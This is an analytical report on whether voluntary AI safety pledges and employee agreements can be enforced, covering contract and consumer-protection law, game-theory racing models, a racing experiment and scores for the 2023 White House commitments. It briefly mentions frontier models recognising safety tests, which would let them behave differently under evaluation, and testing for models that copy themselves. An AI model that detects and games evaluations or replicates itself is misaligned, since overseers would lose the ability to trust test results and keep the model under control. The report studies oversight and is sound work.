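# Can voluntary AI safety commitments and employee agreements be enforced under competition?

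## What makes a safety promise binding

AI safety commitments are promises by AI companies to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft, or hold them back if they prove too risky. Most come from frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, whose models are among the most capable of the day. People call these commitments voluntary because no law required most of them. Some are joint statements with a government, like the eight pledges that seven companies made at the White House in July 2023. Others appear in a safety framework, a developer's policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them.

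Suppose a developer promises on its blog to test every new model for the ability to help make biological weapons. It also hires an engineer on a signed contract at $300,000 a year. A year later, it has skipped a test and stopped paying the engineer. She can sue and will probably win, because the contract names her, she worked in return for the money, and her loss is easy to calculate. A blog reader who hears about the skipped test lacks these grounds for suing. No contract names him, he gave the company nothing for its promise, and he would struggle to show a judge what he lost.

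### Contract

American courts have considered promises much like the blog post in lawsuits over airlines' privacy policies. After the attacks of September 2001, Northwest Airlines gave NASA its passengers' names, addresses, credit card numbers and itineraries. Customers sued, saying the airline had broken the privacy policy on its website. In *Dyer v. Northwest Airlines Corporations* (2004), the U.S. District Court for the District of North Dakota applied the ordinary test, which requires a plaintiff to show a contract, a breach and resulting damage. The judge dismissed the claim because "broad statements of company policy do not generally give rise to contract claims", no plaintiff claimed to have read the policy, and none had shown a loss. The ruling is weaker authority than it looks, because the customers had by then abandoned the contract claim and nobody argued their side of it.

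Customers also lost in other cases, on different grounds. In the parallel Minnesota case, the technology news site LWN reported, the court found that the policy's wording let Northwest decide which third parties might need the information. JetBlue handed over more than five million passenger records, and the court in that case was willing to assume that the privacy policy was a contract, but the passengers lost because the breach had cost them no money. In *When Does a Privacy Policy Breach Support a Breach of Contract Claim?*, the legal scholar Goldman found the reasoning correct as far as it went but the result unsettling, since privacy breaches rarely cost customers money. According to the law firm FBT Gibbons' *Do We Have a Contract?*, Delta won because its policy expressly disclaimed any contract with customers.

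The lack of a loss is probably the hardest of these obstacles for a safety pledge to overcome. Better drafting can fix vague wording, but the harm that a skipped test might cause has usually not happened yet, and if it does happen, it may fall on people who never dealt with the company.

A promise to the public can still be a contract. In *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company* (1892), the England and Wales Court of Appeal enforced an advertisement that offered £100 to anyone who caught influenza after using the company's "smoke ball" three times daily for two weeks. The advertisement said the company had deposited £1,000 with a bank to show its sincerity. Mrs Carlill used the ball as directed and caught influenza. The company argued that the advertisement was a mere puff, that its terms were too vague, that it had promised nothing to anyone in particular, and that she had never told it she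 accepted. The judges rejected all of these arguments. They held that the deposit showed the company meant its promise, and that an offer to the whole world becomes a contract with anyone who performs its conditions, without separate notice of acceptance. They also found that she had given something in return, since she had gone to some inconvenience at the company's request and public use of the ball would help its sales. Lord Justice Bowen added that a company that makes extravagant promises probably does so because it pays, and that their extravagance does not excuse the company from keeping them.

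A developer could write a safety pledge like that, with money on deposit and a condition for an outsider to meet, such as finding a particular flaw in a model. But a developer that merely promises to test its own models sets no condition for readers to meet, so they can't turn the promise into a contract that way.

Signing a document does not necessarily make it a contract, either. William Casey, a bank employee, sued his employer for not following the policies in its staff manual. He had signed an acknowledgement form that came with the manual, but the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire held in *William Casey v. St. Mary's Bank* (2023) that the policies were not a contract. A practice guide's chapter on *Implied Contracts* advises employers to prevent policies from becoming binding by writing that the company "encourages" a practice, instead of guaranteeing it, and by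 reserving the right not to apply it. The chapter also warns that courts have sometimes enforced statements in job offer letters. An engineer may therefore have a claim if her offer letter includes a definite promise about safety work, but not if the same words appear only in a handbook.

### Other ways a promise can bind

Courts sometimes enforce a promise that was never a contract, under a rule called promissory estoppel. According to FindLaw's *Promissory Estoppel*, the rule applies when someone reasonably relies on a promise and suffers financial harm by acting on it. Open Casebook's *Promissory estoppel* traces the rule partly to gifts to churches. For example, fifty parishioners pledge money for a meetinghouse, the church starts building, and one of them declines to pay.

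A Minnesota case shows how much reliance on a promise can matter. Reporters from two newspapers promised not to name a source, Cohen, but their editors overruled them and printed his name. According to the case brief on LSD.law, his employer fired him the same day. The Minnesota Supreme Court (1990) first held that he could recover nothing, because the promise was not a contract and, in this case, reliance would not help him either. The US Supreme Court then held that the constitutional protection of the press did not bar a claim based on reliance. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media Co* (1992), the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld the jury's award of $200,000 on that ground. A researcher who turned down another job because a developer had promised her team computing power for safety work would be in a fairly similar position to Cohen. The general public is in a very different position, because it has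 mostly done nothing in reliance on AI companies' pledges.

Under consumer-protection law, a regulator brings the case. In the United States this is mainly the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against deception. Reed Smith's *FTC Proposes Policy Prohibiting Deceptive Steering of AI Products and Services* defines deception as a material statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. False claims are easiest to catch when they are measurable. Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text as "98 percent accurate", but independent testing found far lower accuracy, and Inside Privacy's *FTC Challenges Deceptive Artificial Intelligence Claims* reports that the company settled. The FTC has also pursued companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary privacy schemes. Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary*,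 a law firm's post from July 2023, argued that the FTC could enforce the White House pledges in the same way.

A regulator may be unable to bring a deception case without a definite statement that misleads consumers, a limit that the International Center for Law & Economics has stressed in comments to the FTC. The regulator must also be willing to pursue the case. When a privacy group complained to the Department of Transportation that Northwest's handover of passenger data was a deceptive practice, the department dismissed the complaint. Deception law also seems unlikely to hold a company to a pledge that it openly drops. The FTC has warned companies against secretly rewriting their privacy terms, but a developer that announces a change of policy is no longer misleading anyone about it.

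Charity law requires a charity's directors to use its assets for the purpose in its founding documents. In the United States, the state attorney general can generally take them to court if they do not, which matters for OpenAI because it began as a nonprofit. Under company law, the directors of an ordinary company owe their duties to the company and its shareholders. A shareholder who lost money because executives lied about safety testing might have a claim, but a member of the public who is frightened and has suffered no other harm does not.

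A legislature can also attach a penalty to breaking a promise. California did this in SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Each company still writes the framework, but the state can now fine a company that departs from its own.

Where none of this applies, only reputation holds a company to its promise. Legal scholars use the term "soft law" for standards and codes that set expectations no government can directly enforce. Marchant's *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence* points out that others may enforce them indirectly. An insurer, for instance, could refuse to cover a company that ignores an accepted code. Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* describes a database of 634 soft-law programmes for AI worldwide, about two-thirds of which had no public mechanism for ensuring they were carried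 out. The article favours soft law, so there was no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

### Four questions and two pledges

The legal routes for enforcing a promise depend on whom the company owes it to, what would count as a breach, who could see one, and what would follow. These questions overlap with a test from political theory that *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) applies to AI governance. Under that test, accountability requires information about what the company did, a competent body to which it must justify itself, and a power to impose consequences. Rost judges that voluntary commitments by AI developers fail the test because the developers write the standards, run the evaluations and decide what to do about the results. Rost acknowledges that these ratings are one analyst's, but it is hard to dispute that developers fill all three roles.

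Suppose a company pledges, "We will prioritise safety." It owes this to nobody in particular. A breach is almost impossible to define, because the company has not said what safety takes priority over, or by how much. Only people in the company's budget meetings could see a breach, and the consequence would be at most a week of bad press. Real documents contain wording nearly as weak. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, six companies wrote that they "believe" each company "should" put certain controls in place. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* observes that a government lawyer would strike out both words as unfalsifiable and write "will" or "shall".

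A second invented pledge might read, "By 1 March an outside laboratory, which we name here, will run a named test of whether our next model can help a novice make a dangerous virus. The laboratory will publish the score. If the score is above 20 per cent, we will not release the model." This is an if-then commitment, a form that Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) recommends partly because people can agree on it without agreeing on whether the danger is near. The "if" condition could realistically be met. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that the models had crossed a threshold.

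The second pledge does much better on two of the questions. A breach is now easy to recognise (the date passes without a score, or the company releases a model that scored 35), and the laboratory and its readers can see it. The pledge improves less on the other two, because the company still owes the promise to the public at large and no particular penalty follows a breach. Precision helps mainly by making other means of enforcement usable. A regulator could treat a false claim to have passed the test much as the FTC treated Workado's 98 per cent claim, and a customer could copy the terms into a purchase contract.

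Precise wording can also narrow a promise until it covers very little. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) notes that the White House pledges of July 2023 applied to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so a company could release a model that matched its rivals' without breaching them. A company can do all the testing it pledged and still have a dangerous model. Rost cites research in which frontier models recognised safety tests with nearly 80 per cent accuracy, and notes that a test can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one.

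### Verification and enforcement

Verification means checking whether a company did what it promised, using evidence the company does not control. Enforcement means penalizing a company that breaks its promise, whether through a court, a regulator, a contract partner, its staff or the market. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on attaching checking devices to AI chips, distinguishes the two by time, with verification giving assurance about what has happened so far and enforcement extending it into the future.

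The airline cases show why a promise needs both a way to detect a breach and a remedy for it. Once the handovers came to light, it was clear that JetBlue had broken its word, but its passengers still got nothing. Before then, Northwest's passengers could not have used even the best contract, because they did not know anything had happened. Enforcement is also weak where a company can evade it. The hardware paper argues that putting enforcement devices on only some chips would add little to verification, since a developer willing to break the rules openly could move its work to other chips. American law on foreign investment requires both detection and enforcement: CFIUS, the committee that reviews such deals, may make agreements with companies to reduce a security risk, and those agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable.

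### Rivals and staff

Competition gives companies a reason to break promises they may have sincerely wanted to keep. This is a collective-action problem, in which everyone would gain from shared restraint but each gains by not restraining itself. Suppose two developers would both prefer to spend three more months on testing. If both wait, neither loses its place, but if only one waits, the other takes its customers, and both know this. Gallagher argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the same pressure is behind recent lapses at several companies, and that it grows with the money at stake because whoever pauses falls behind rivals that do not. A developer can respond by making its commitment competitor-contingent, meaning it applies only if rivals do the same, but it must then verify their conduct as well as prove its own. Penalties can also change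 these incentives. In the formal model in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), voluntary agreements work when peers or an institution punish those who break them.

Bargaining power is the ability to get better terms out of an agreement, and it comes largely from being able to walk away. It bears on safety promises because staff are often the only people placed to see a breach, and the terms they sign affect whether they can afford to mention it. On paper the two sides are equal. Under the American rule of at-will employment, whose spread in the nineteenth century Pedersen (2008), in *A Subjective Approach to Contracts?*, traces, either side may end a job of indefinite length whenever it likes. What they lose by doing so is another matter. The employee loses her income and perhaps her standing in a small field. The employer loses her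 skills and the months it takes to replace her, which a large company will hardly notice in most cases but may feel badly if she is one of a few people who can do the work and a rival is waiting to hire her. (Competition between developers, so bad for restraint, is good for her here.)

Unvested shares, which the company has granted but the employee has not yet earned, shift leverage back to the employer. If she is granted $2 million in shares that vest evenly over four years and leaves after one, she gives up $1.5 million at the original value, and more if the company has grown. Confidentiality terms may also prevent her from showing a journalist or future colleague the document that proves her right, so she takes the risk of speaking without the evidence that would make people believe her. If the dispute reaches court, each side in the United States usually pays its own lawyers. The company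 can treat the bill as a routine expense, while she has to weigh it against her savings, quite possibly with no salary coming in.

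## How competition affects a promise to go slowly: models and experiments

Economists use game theory to study how rivals put pressure on each other's promises. They specify what each company can choose and what each company gets from each combination of choices, then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no company would gain by changing only its own. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, does this for competing AI labs and calculates how much faster they go than they would under one rule that bound them all.

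### One prize and a shared catastrophe

In Gan's model, the race begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power between customers, safety research and capability research, which makes models more powerful. Gan fixes the safety share at 5 per cent, so each lab chooses only x, the share for capability research, and must keep it constant throughout the race.

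A lab with a larger x finishes sooner. It takes T months, and each extra unit of x saves it τ months. In Gan's main scenario, a larger x also adds danger, because safety researchers have learned less by the time each new level of capability arrives. If all labs use the same x, the total danger over the whole period is H, and the probability of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). An H of 0.06 means a probability of about 6 per cent, and an H of 1.39 means 75 per cent. Each of the N labs contributes one Nth of the danger, and a catastrophe at any of them leaves all of them with nothing.

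If there is no catastrophe, every lab keeps a business worth B, and one lab also wins a prize worth Π, which stands for commercial leadership of the industry. A lab wins the prize with probability p. Each month of lead over a rival multiplies its odds against that rival by e^κ, so κ measures how much the market rewards arriving early. Gan sets κ at 0.075 a month, which means that a year's lead multiplies the odds by about 2.5. Finally, r is the monthly discount rate, or how much less a payoff is worth for coming a month later. The lab's expected payoff is

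(chance that no lab causes a catastrophe) × e^(−rT) × (B + Πp).

### What a month's delay costs

V is the amount by which H falls if every lab finishes a month later. It equals H′/τ, where H′ is the danger that an extra unit of x adds and τ is the number of months that unit saves. If V is 1 per cent, a one-month delay lowers H by 0.01.

A lab that waits alone removes only its own part of the danger, V/N. It pays for the month in two ways. It loses r to discounting, and it loses some of its chance at the prize. When the labs are level, each wins with probability 1/N, and a month's delay lowers that probability by κ(1/N)(1 − 1/N). As a proportion of the lab's payoff, this comes to κ(N−1)π/N, where π is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake, or Π/(Π + NB). The lab therefore accepts the extra month only if

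V/N ≥ r + κ(N−1)π/N.

Multiplying both sides by N gives V ≥ Nr + κ(N−1)π. Gan calls the right-hand side the racing hurdle. For three labs, with r at 0.25 per cent a month and π at 0.5 (a prize worth three times B), Nr is 0.75 per cent and κ(N−1)π is 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or 7.5 per cent. Adding the two gives a hurdle of about 8.3 per cent a month.

If all the labs wait together under a common rule, nobody's odds of winning change, and the calculation includes all the danger instead of a third of it. The only remaining loss is from discounting, so a month's delay is worthwhile whenever V is at least 0.25 per cent. Suppose a month's delay by everyone would remove 3 per cent. That is well above the threshold, so the labs would wait under the common rule. A single lab would remove 1 per cent by waiting but lose 2.75 per cent, so it carries on.

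In Gan's main scenario, racing labs put half their computing power into capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they put in 0.06 per cent, finish in 69 months and face a 6 per cent probability. That would nearly halt capability research, and it would be hard to get anyone to agree to it. If the rule may delay the finish by no more than 12 months, the lowest achievable probability of catastrophe is 47 per cent, with a finish in 30 months.

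### Why a pledge to keep the common pace would not hold

If a lab speeds up by a month from the common pace, it gains 2.75 per cent and bears a third of the 0.25 per cent in extra danger, or about 0.08 per cent. This is true of every lab, including one that sincerely preferred the common pace when it signed. Gan's payoff formula and reported research shares give approximately the following expected payoffs, in units of B.

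| What the labs do | Payoff to one lab | Payoff to each of the other two | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 0.48 | 0.48 | 75% |
| All three keep the common pace | 1.59 | 1.59 | 6% |
| One lab races and the other two keep the common pace | 2.24 | 0.54 | 39% |
| One lab keeps the common pace and the other two race | 0.38 | 1.01 | 57% |

All three labs do more than three times as well if they all keep the common pace as they do if they all race. But if two keep it, the third can do even better by racing, although this makes a catastrophe over six times as likely and could destroy the third lab too.

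In the last row, only one lab restrains itself. Its two rivals ease off from 50 per cent research to 35, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. Gan puts this at 27 per cent of what the same restraint would achieve if it bound everyone. For a lab that restrains itself less, going down to 10 per cent research, the figure is 30 per cent. One lab's restraint can therefore benefit the public considerably, but that lab ends up about a fifth worse off than if it had raced, while its rivals' payoffs roughly double. Rivals might not ease off at all if the prize were smaller. Near the point where all labs are level, they respond to a little restraint by speeding up when Π/B is below N(N−2), which is 3 for three labs.

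A promise to do more safety work does not commit a lab to go slowly. When Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 per cent, the labs use some of the added protection to race harder, and the probability of catastrophe falls only to 54 per cent. Under a common rule on speed, the same safety share would bring it down to 4 per cent. Gan concludes that the White House Accord, which covers safety controls but not speed, would not slow the race.

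### How far to trust the numbers

Gan took the 18 months, the 75 per cent and the number of companies as inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, whose figures are judgements. Gan also assumed the 50 per cent research share, the discount rate, the size of the prize and a doubling of computing power every six months. The model then calculates that if racing gave 18 months and 75 per cent, a common rule would give 69 months and 6 per cent.

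The racing hurdle is also partly circular. At 50 per cent research, V is 8.3 per cent, but discounting and the shared danger together explain only 0.75 per cent of it, and Gan chose κ to supply the rest. Nobody has measured how much labs value leadership, so the figure shows only how much they would have to value it if they do race that hard in the face of that much danger.

Competition matters less when the assumed danger is lower. When Gan starts from a 25 per cent probability of catastrophe, the racing hurdle falls to 1.7 per cent, still about seven times the common rule's. Below a starting probability of about 12 per cent, no value of κ fits, because labs that bore only a third of the danger they added would exceed 50 per cent research even with no prize to win. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites have medians of 5 to 10 per cent. Gan replies that a probability that assumes a fast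 takeoff should be higher than a general one, which is fair but doesn't justify 75 per cent. The finding that competing labs go faster than a common rule would allow is much more reliable than any of the figures, since it follows from the algebra wherever V rises with x.

This is a November 2026 working paper by a single author, Gan. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to work out and check the algebra, write the code behind the figures and edit the text, and reports having checked all of the output. A reader can verify the racing hurdle by hand in a few lines, but the probabilities depend on the code.

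### If customers, insurers or staff reward safety

Gan leaves customers' payments out of the labs' payoffs. In reality, a lab that cut capability research would have more computing power for customers and would earn something from them, so this omission probably makes the model overstate how much a lab loses by going slowly. Customers could also change κ. If they cared half as much about who arrived first, Gan's labs would cut research to 8 per cent, and the probability of catastrophe would fall to 49 per cent. If they cared twice as much, research would rise to its ceiling of 95 per cent. Which case is more realistic depends on whether buyers will wait for a safer model when a more capable one is already on sale.

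An insurer, a court or a large customer could also charge a lab for speed. To lower the racing hurdle to the level under the common rule, the charge would have to be about 2.7 per cent of the lab's expected payoff for each month gained. For a lab with an expected payoff of $500 billion, that is about $13 billion for each month gained. Insurers seem unlikely to impose such a charge on their own, because they base premiums on the claims they expect to pay, and a catastrophe that ended every company would leave nobody to file a claim.

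Staff may have more leverage, since they can affect speed directly. If researchers leave a lab that breaks its pledge, and replacing them takes months, the lab loses part of the lead it hoped to gain by breaking the pledge.

Gan also finds that, even without a pledge, labs would slow to the common pace if they all published every capability finding immediately, because none could then get ahead. But real labs publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

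### Rivals who can react

The labs in Gan's model choose a speed once and never revise it. Developers in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), an earlier model of the same problem, also decide only once, and the advantage of finishing first can lead them to sacrifice safety. Nobody in such a game can respond to a broken promise, so it is unsurprising that promises fail.

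*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that observe each other and can change speed at any time, from a complete pause to a maximum speed. Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed g, which is below that maximum. A disaster that ends both firms' profits can happen only if the more advanced firm is ahead of safety knowledge. Racing means always going at maximum speed, and pacing means roughly staying level with safety knowledge.

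The outcome depends on how the risk of disaster compares with the profits from speed. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them.

- If the risk is below (1−g)(α−β), the firms race, and lasting joint pacing from a level start is not an equilibrium.
- If it is between (1−g)(α−β) and (1−g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
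- If it is above (1−g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

In the middle range, each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with α at 2, β at 1 and g at one half, which makes the two limits 0.5 and 1, and they set the risk at 0.9. Both firms would prefer to pace. But if the rival is going to race regardless, a leader that slows for a while gets 0.3396 and one that races gets 0.3448. The difference is only about 1.5 per cent, but it is enough to keep both racing. A public promise might help here even if no court could enforce it, because each firm wants to pace if it believes the other will.

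The threat of a future race can also hold the firms to the slower pace. Each firm keeps to that pace as long as the other does, and races forever once the other breaks away. Fudenberg and Koh show that, as long as the risk stays below the upper limit, this works if and only if both firms prefer pacing together to racing together at every point. The labs in Gan's model also prefer the common pace, by a wide margin, but cannot keep to it. The results differ mainly because Gan's labs cannot retaliate. Gan acknowledges that letting labs respond to each other over time could change the results.

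Real developers can change speed, so Fudenberg and Koh's assumption is more realistic here. But their game has no finishing line. If one company could win the whole market in a few months, its rivals' threat to race afterwards would do little to deter it, and Gan's one-off choice may then be the better description.

Retaliation also requires the other firm to notice the cheating. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay L between when a firm develops a model internally and when its rival finds out. A firm that cheats can build a lead of L(1−g) before its rival responds. If the delay is six months and g is one half, the lead equals three months of work at full speed. Pacing fails when the risk is low and survives when it is high, whatever the delay. In the middle range of risk, it survives only if the delay is shorter than some limit. They suggest that an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with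 continuing access to a company's models, could shorten the delay, which would make companies better off by letting them prove their restraint.

### Promises that depend on a rival's promise

A developer deciding whether to go slowly faces two problems. It may be the only one that waits, a fear that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has voiced. And if the others do wait, it will be tempted to break away. A competitor-contingent commitment addresses the first problem. With the payoffs above, a lab that offers to keep the common pace if both rivals do the same gets 0.48 if they refuse, because it keeps racing, and 1.59 if they accept and keep their word. With an unconditional promise, it would get only 0.38 if they refused. A conditional promise still needs a penalty, because any of the labs could get 2.24 by cheating.

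*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* models pairs of developers racing over about 100 rounds for a prize worth far more than anything they earn along the way. In each round they can work safely, or skip the precautions and go one and a half times as fast. Before the race, each can offer to commit to working safely, and the commitment stands only if both agree. If a developer commits and then cheats, either its partner or an institution can punish it by slowing it down. A partner that does this also loses some speed. Developers copy whichever strategies earn the most, and the researchers calculate which ones become common.

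When the risk is high but not extreme, skipping precautions benefits each developer individually, although all would do better if they all worked safely. In the lower part of that range, the strategy that spreads is to commit, work safely if the partner also commits, go fast if it doesn't, and punish partners that break their commitment. This strategy does well because a developer gains nothing by refusing to commit, since its partner then goes just as fast. If punishment is weak or harms the punisher too much, some developers commit and then cheat. The researchers suggest damage to a cheat's public reputation as one remedy.

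They also find that developers should be free to stay out of the agreement, because at low risk everyone does better by going fast. But their model assumes that a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk, which suits AI poorly. If it also harmed the public or a rival, going fast would look worse for everyone, and the freedom to stay out would be harder to defend. The models by Gan and by Fudenberg and Koh include harm to rivals, but they also leave out harm to the public.

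Conditional promises also have a drawback that is not included in the companies' payoffs. If rivals refuse, the lab races, and in Gan's scenario the probability of catastrophe stays at 75 per cent instead of falling to 57. A lab that cared mainly about the public might reasonably go slowly even if its rivals refused.

### An experiment with paid volunteers

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a race of this kind for money. Han also worked on the commitment model. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and 340 finished. The main analysis covers 338 people and 2,888 decisions.

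Each player played a technology company competing against one other player. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and also paid more immediately. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of this rose with the proportion of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

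In a game of average length, two players who always chose Safe would expect 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe would expect about 61 in the 10 per cent group but only about 7 in the 90 per cent group. The players responded to this much less than one might think. On average they chose Unsafe 64.0 per cent of the time in the 10 per cent group, 55.8 in the 60 per cent group and 56.4 in the 90 per cent group. (A figure caption in the paper has the direction reversed, but the table of averages and the regressions agree with these numbers.)

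Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be safer at 90 per cent than at 60, and that players' general appetite for risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10 per cent group after seeing the first results. About 69 per cent of its members were South African, compared with 23 and 43 per cent in the other two groups. The difference between the groups is no longer statistically significant once the analysis controls for nationality and other characteristics.

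The main findings come from analyses the researchers had not planned. In one version of the analysis, the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if their opponent had just done so. In the planned version, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance. The planned version accounts for each pair's general level of risk-taking, so some of the larger effect may come from pairs in which both players were reckless throughout, rather than from players responding to each other.

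The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. In one version of the analysis, players who were behind chose Unsafe more often, but the effect was barely statistically significant and appeared only when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, those who were behind were estimated to choose Unsafe less often.

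Still, the way players responded to one another fits models in which companies react to their rivals better than models in which companies choose a speed once. The results may not apply well to companies, since the players had a few pounds at stake for about twenty minutes. Every player also had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much of the unsafe play was due to competition. Players could not make promises to each other either, and Fernández Domingos and Han list commitments and monitoring among the features that later experiments should add.

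## The 2023 White House and 2024 Seoul pledges

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments on AI safety at the White House. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined them in September, and Apple in July 2024. Elon Musk's xAI never appeared on the public list, and FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* reported that it was unclear whether anyone had asked the company to join.

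The commitments take up about three pages of the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The opening words of each give a fair idea of how binding it is.

| Opening words | What the companies promised |
|---|---|
| "Commit to" | Red-teaming, in which testers inside and outside the company attack a model to find dangerous abilities and weaknesses |
| "Work toward" | Sharing information about risks with governments and other companies |
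| "Invest in" | Protecting unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from hackers and insiders |
| "Incent" | Rewards for outsiders who find and report flaws |
| "Develop and deploy" | Watermarks or other signs that a picture or recording came from AI |
| "Publicly report" | Models' abilities and limits, and their suitable and unsuitable uses |
| "Prioritize" | Research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy |
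| "Develop and deploy" | AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer |

A company that did no red-teaming would plainly break its commitment. It is much harder to tell when a company has broken the promises on information sharing or security, since one meeting a year would count as working toward sharing information and any spending on security would count as investing in it. Some of the detailed terms under these headings are firmer. For instance, companies must limit access to model weights "to those whose job function requires it" and publish a report on every significant new public model within the commitments' scope. The promise about climate change and cancer mostly commits them to building useful products, which they already planned to do. Prem Trivedi of New America's Open Technology Institute told FedScoop that the commitments were broad and unlikely to change much.

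The scope is also narrow, because commitments that mention particular models exclude any that only match the industry frontier. The document illustrates that frontier with GPT-4, Claude 2 and three other models. Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm, interpreted this as covering only the next generation of models in its briefing *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out that specialised systems would probably be excluded too.

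It is also unclear whether the frontier stays where it was in July 2023 or moves with every release. The commitments soon covered nearly every leading model if it stays, but cover only models more capable than all earlier ones if it moves. For the companies that joined in September, the White House changed the point of comparison to each company's own most advanced model. That brought in companies well behind the leaders, though it still left out any model weaker than the company's best.

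The companies "intend" the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force. Nobody has the job of deciding when a regulation is similar enough. But the clause fits the purpose the White House gave for the pledges, which was to serve as a first step towards binding rules.

### Scoring the sixteen companies

The White House set up no way of checking whether the companies kept their commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a passage of the commitments. It counted only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, not leaks or press reports, so a company could raise its score by publishing more.

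One indicator is whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, such as an employee who tries to copy the model weights. The companies had promised a "robust insider threat detection program" as part of their security commitment. To get the point, a company had to show that its programme covered its models or AI services. The researchers collected each company's policies, technical reports and blog posts, and used Perplexity, an AI search service, to look for pages they had missed. Two of the four researchers then scored every company separately, each giving a source and a quotation, and all four discussed any disagreement.

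Anthropic was the only company to earn the point, because its safety framework mentions an insider risk programme. The study did not test whether the programme worked. Palantir received the point by default because, as far as the researchers knew, it did not develop frontier models. Salesforce sells insider-threat detection to its customers but did not get the point, because it had not clearly said that it used any on its own AI systems. The researchers found nothing from Amazon that was specific to its Nova models, and nothing from OpenAI.

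The average score across all 30 indicators was 52 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, ahead of Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, and Apple came last with 13. The companies did worst on securing model weights, where they averaged 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. These figures count Palantir as zero. A table in the paper gives it full marks by default, which raises the average to 23 per cent and reduces the number of zeros to ten. The companies did best on watermarking, where they averaged 92 per cent, but half of them made no audio or image models and got the points automatically.

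A company with excellent security for its weights scores zero if it publishes nothing about that security, the same as a company with none. Companies have decent reasons to keep quiet, since a description of the defences may help a thief. Some of the zeros are even less informative. The researchers judged Meta on Llama 3.3, whose weights Meta had already put online for anyone to download, although the commitment was about protecting unreleased weights.

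Wang and colleagues concede that only the commitment on public reporting promised any disclosure, but argue that it is fair to judge the companies by what they disclose because they made high-profile public promises and have spoken in favour of transparency. They also point out that at least one company met each indicator on weight security, which suggests that the others could have said more without putting their models at risk. This is a good argument for expecting disclosure, especially as public trust was one of the stated aims of the pledges, but the scores still do not measure compliance.

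High scores need the same caution. OpenAI got full marks for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. But Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, an article from the first anniversary of the pledges, reported that OpenAI's reward programme excluded problems with its models. OpenAI could have widened the programme before the study's cut-off date, but Wang and colleagues cite a document from 2023, so they and Transformer seem to have judged the same programme differently. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told Transformer the promise was so vague that a programme with many exclusions arguably kept it.

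OpenAI also got full marks for red-teaming, based on what it had published about its o1 model. Transformer cites a Washington Post report in which a whistleblower said that OpenAI had rushed through its internal tests of an earlier model, GPT-4o, in a week and had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. If that is right, a search of company documents would miss this kind of failure.

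The two assessments agree that some companies' risk testing appeared incomplete. The companies had promised to give significant attention to whether models could copy themselves, but Transformer reported that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test for this. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking, which could be a precursor. Wang and colleagues found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had red-teamed their models for all the risks on the White House list.

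The study also cannot show how much of this work the pledges caused. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74 per cent, while the other ten companies averaged 41. The members include the leading developers, which had commercial reasons to test their models and publish the results even without a pledge.

### The Seoul commitments

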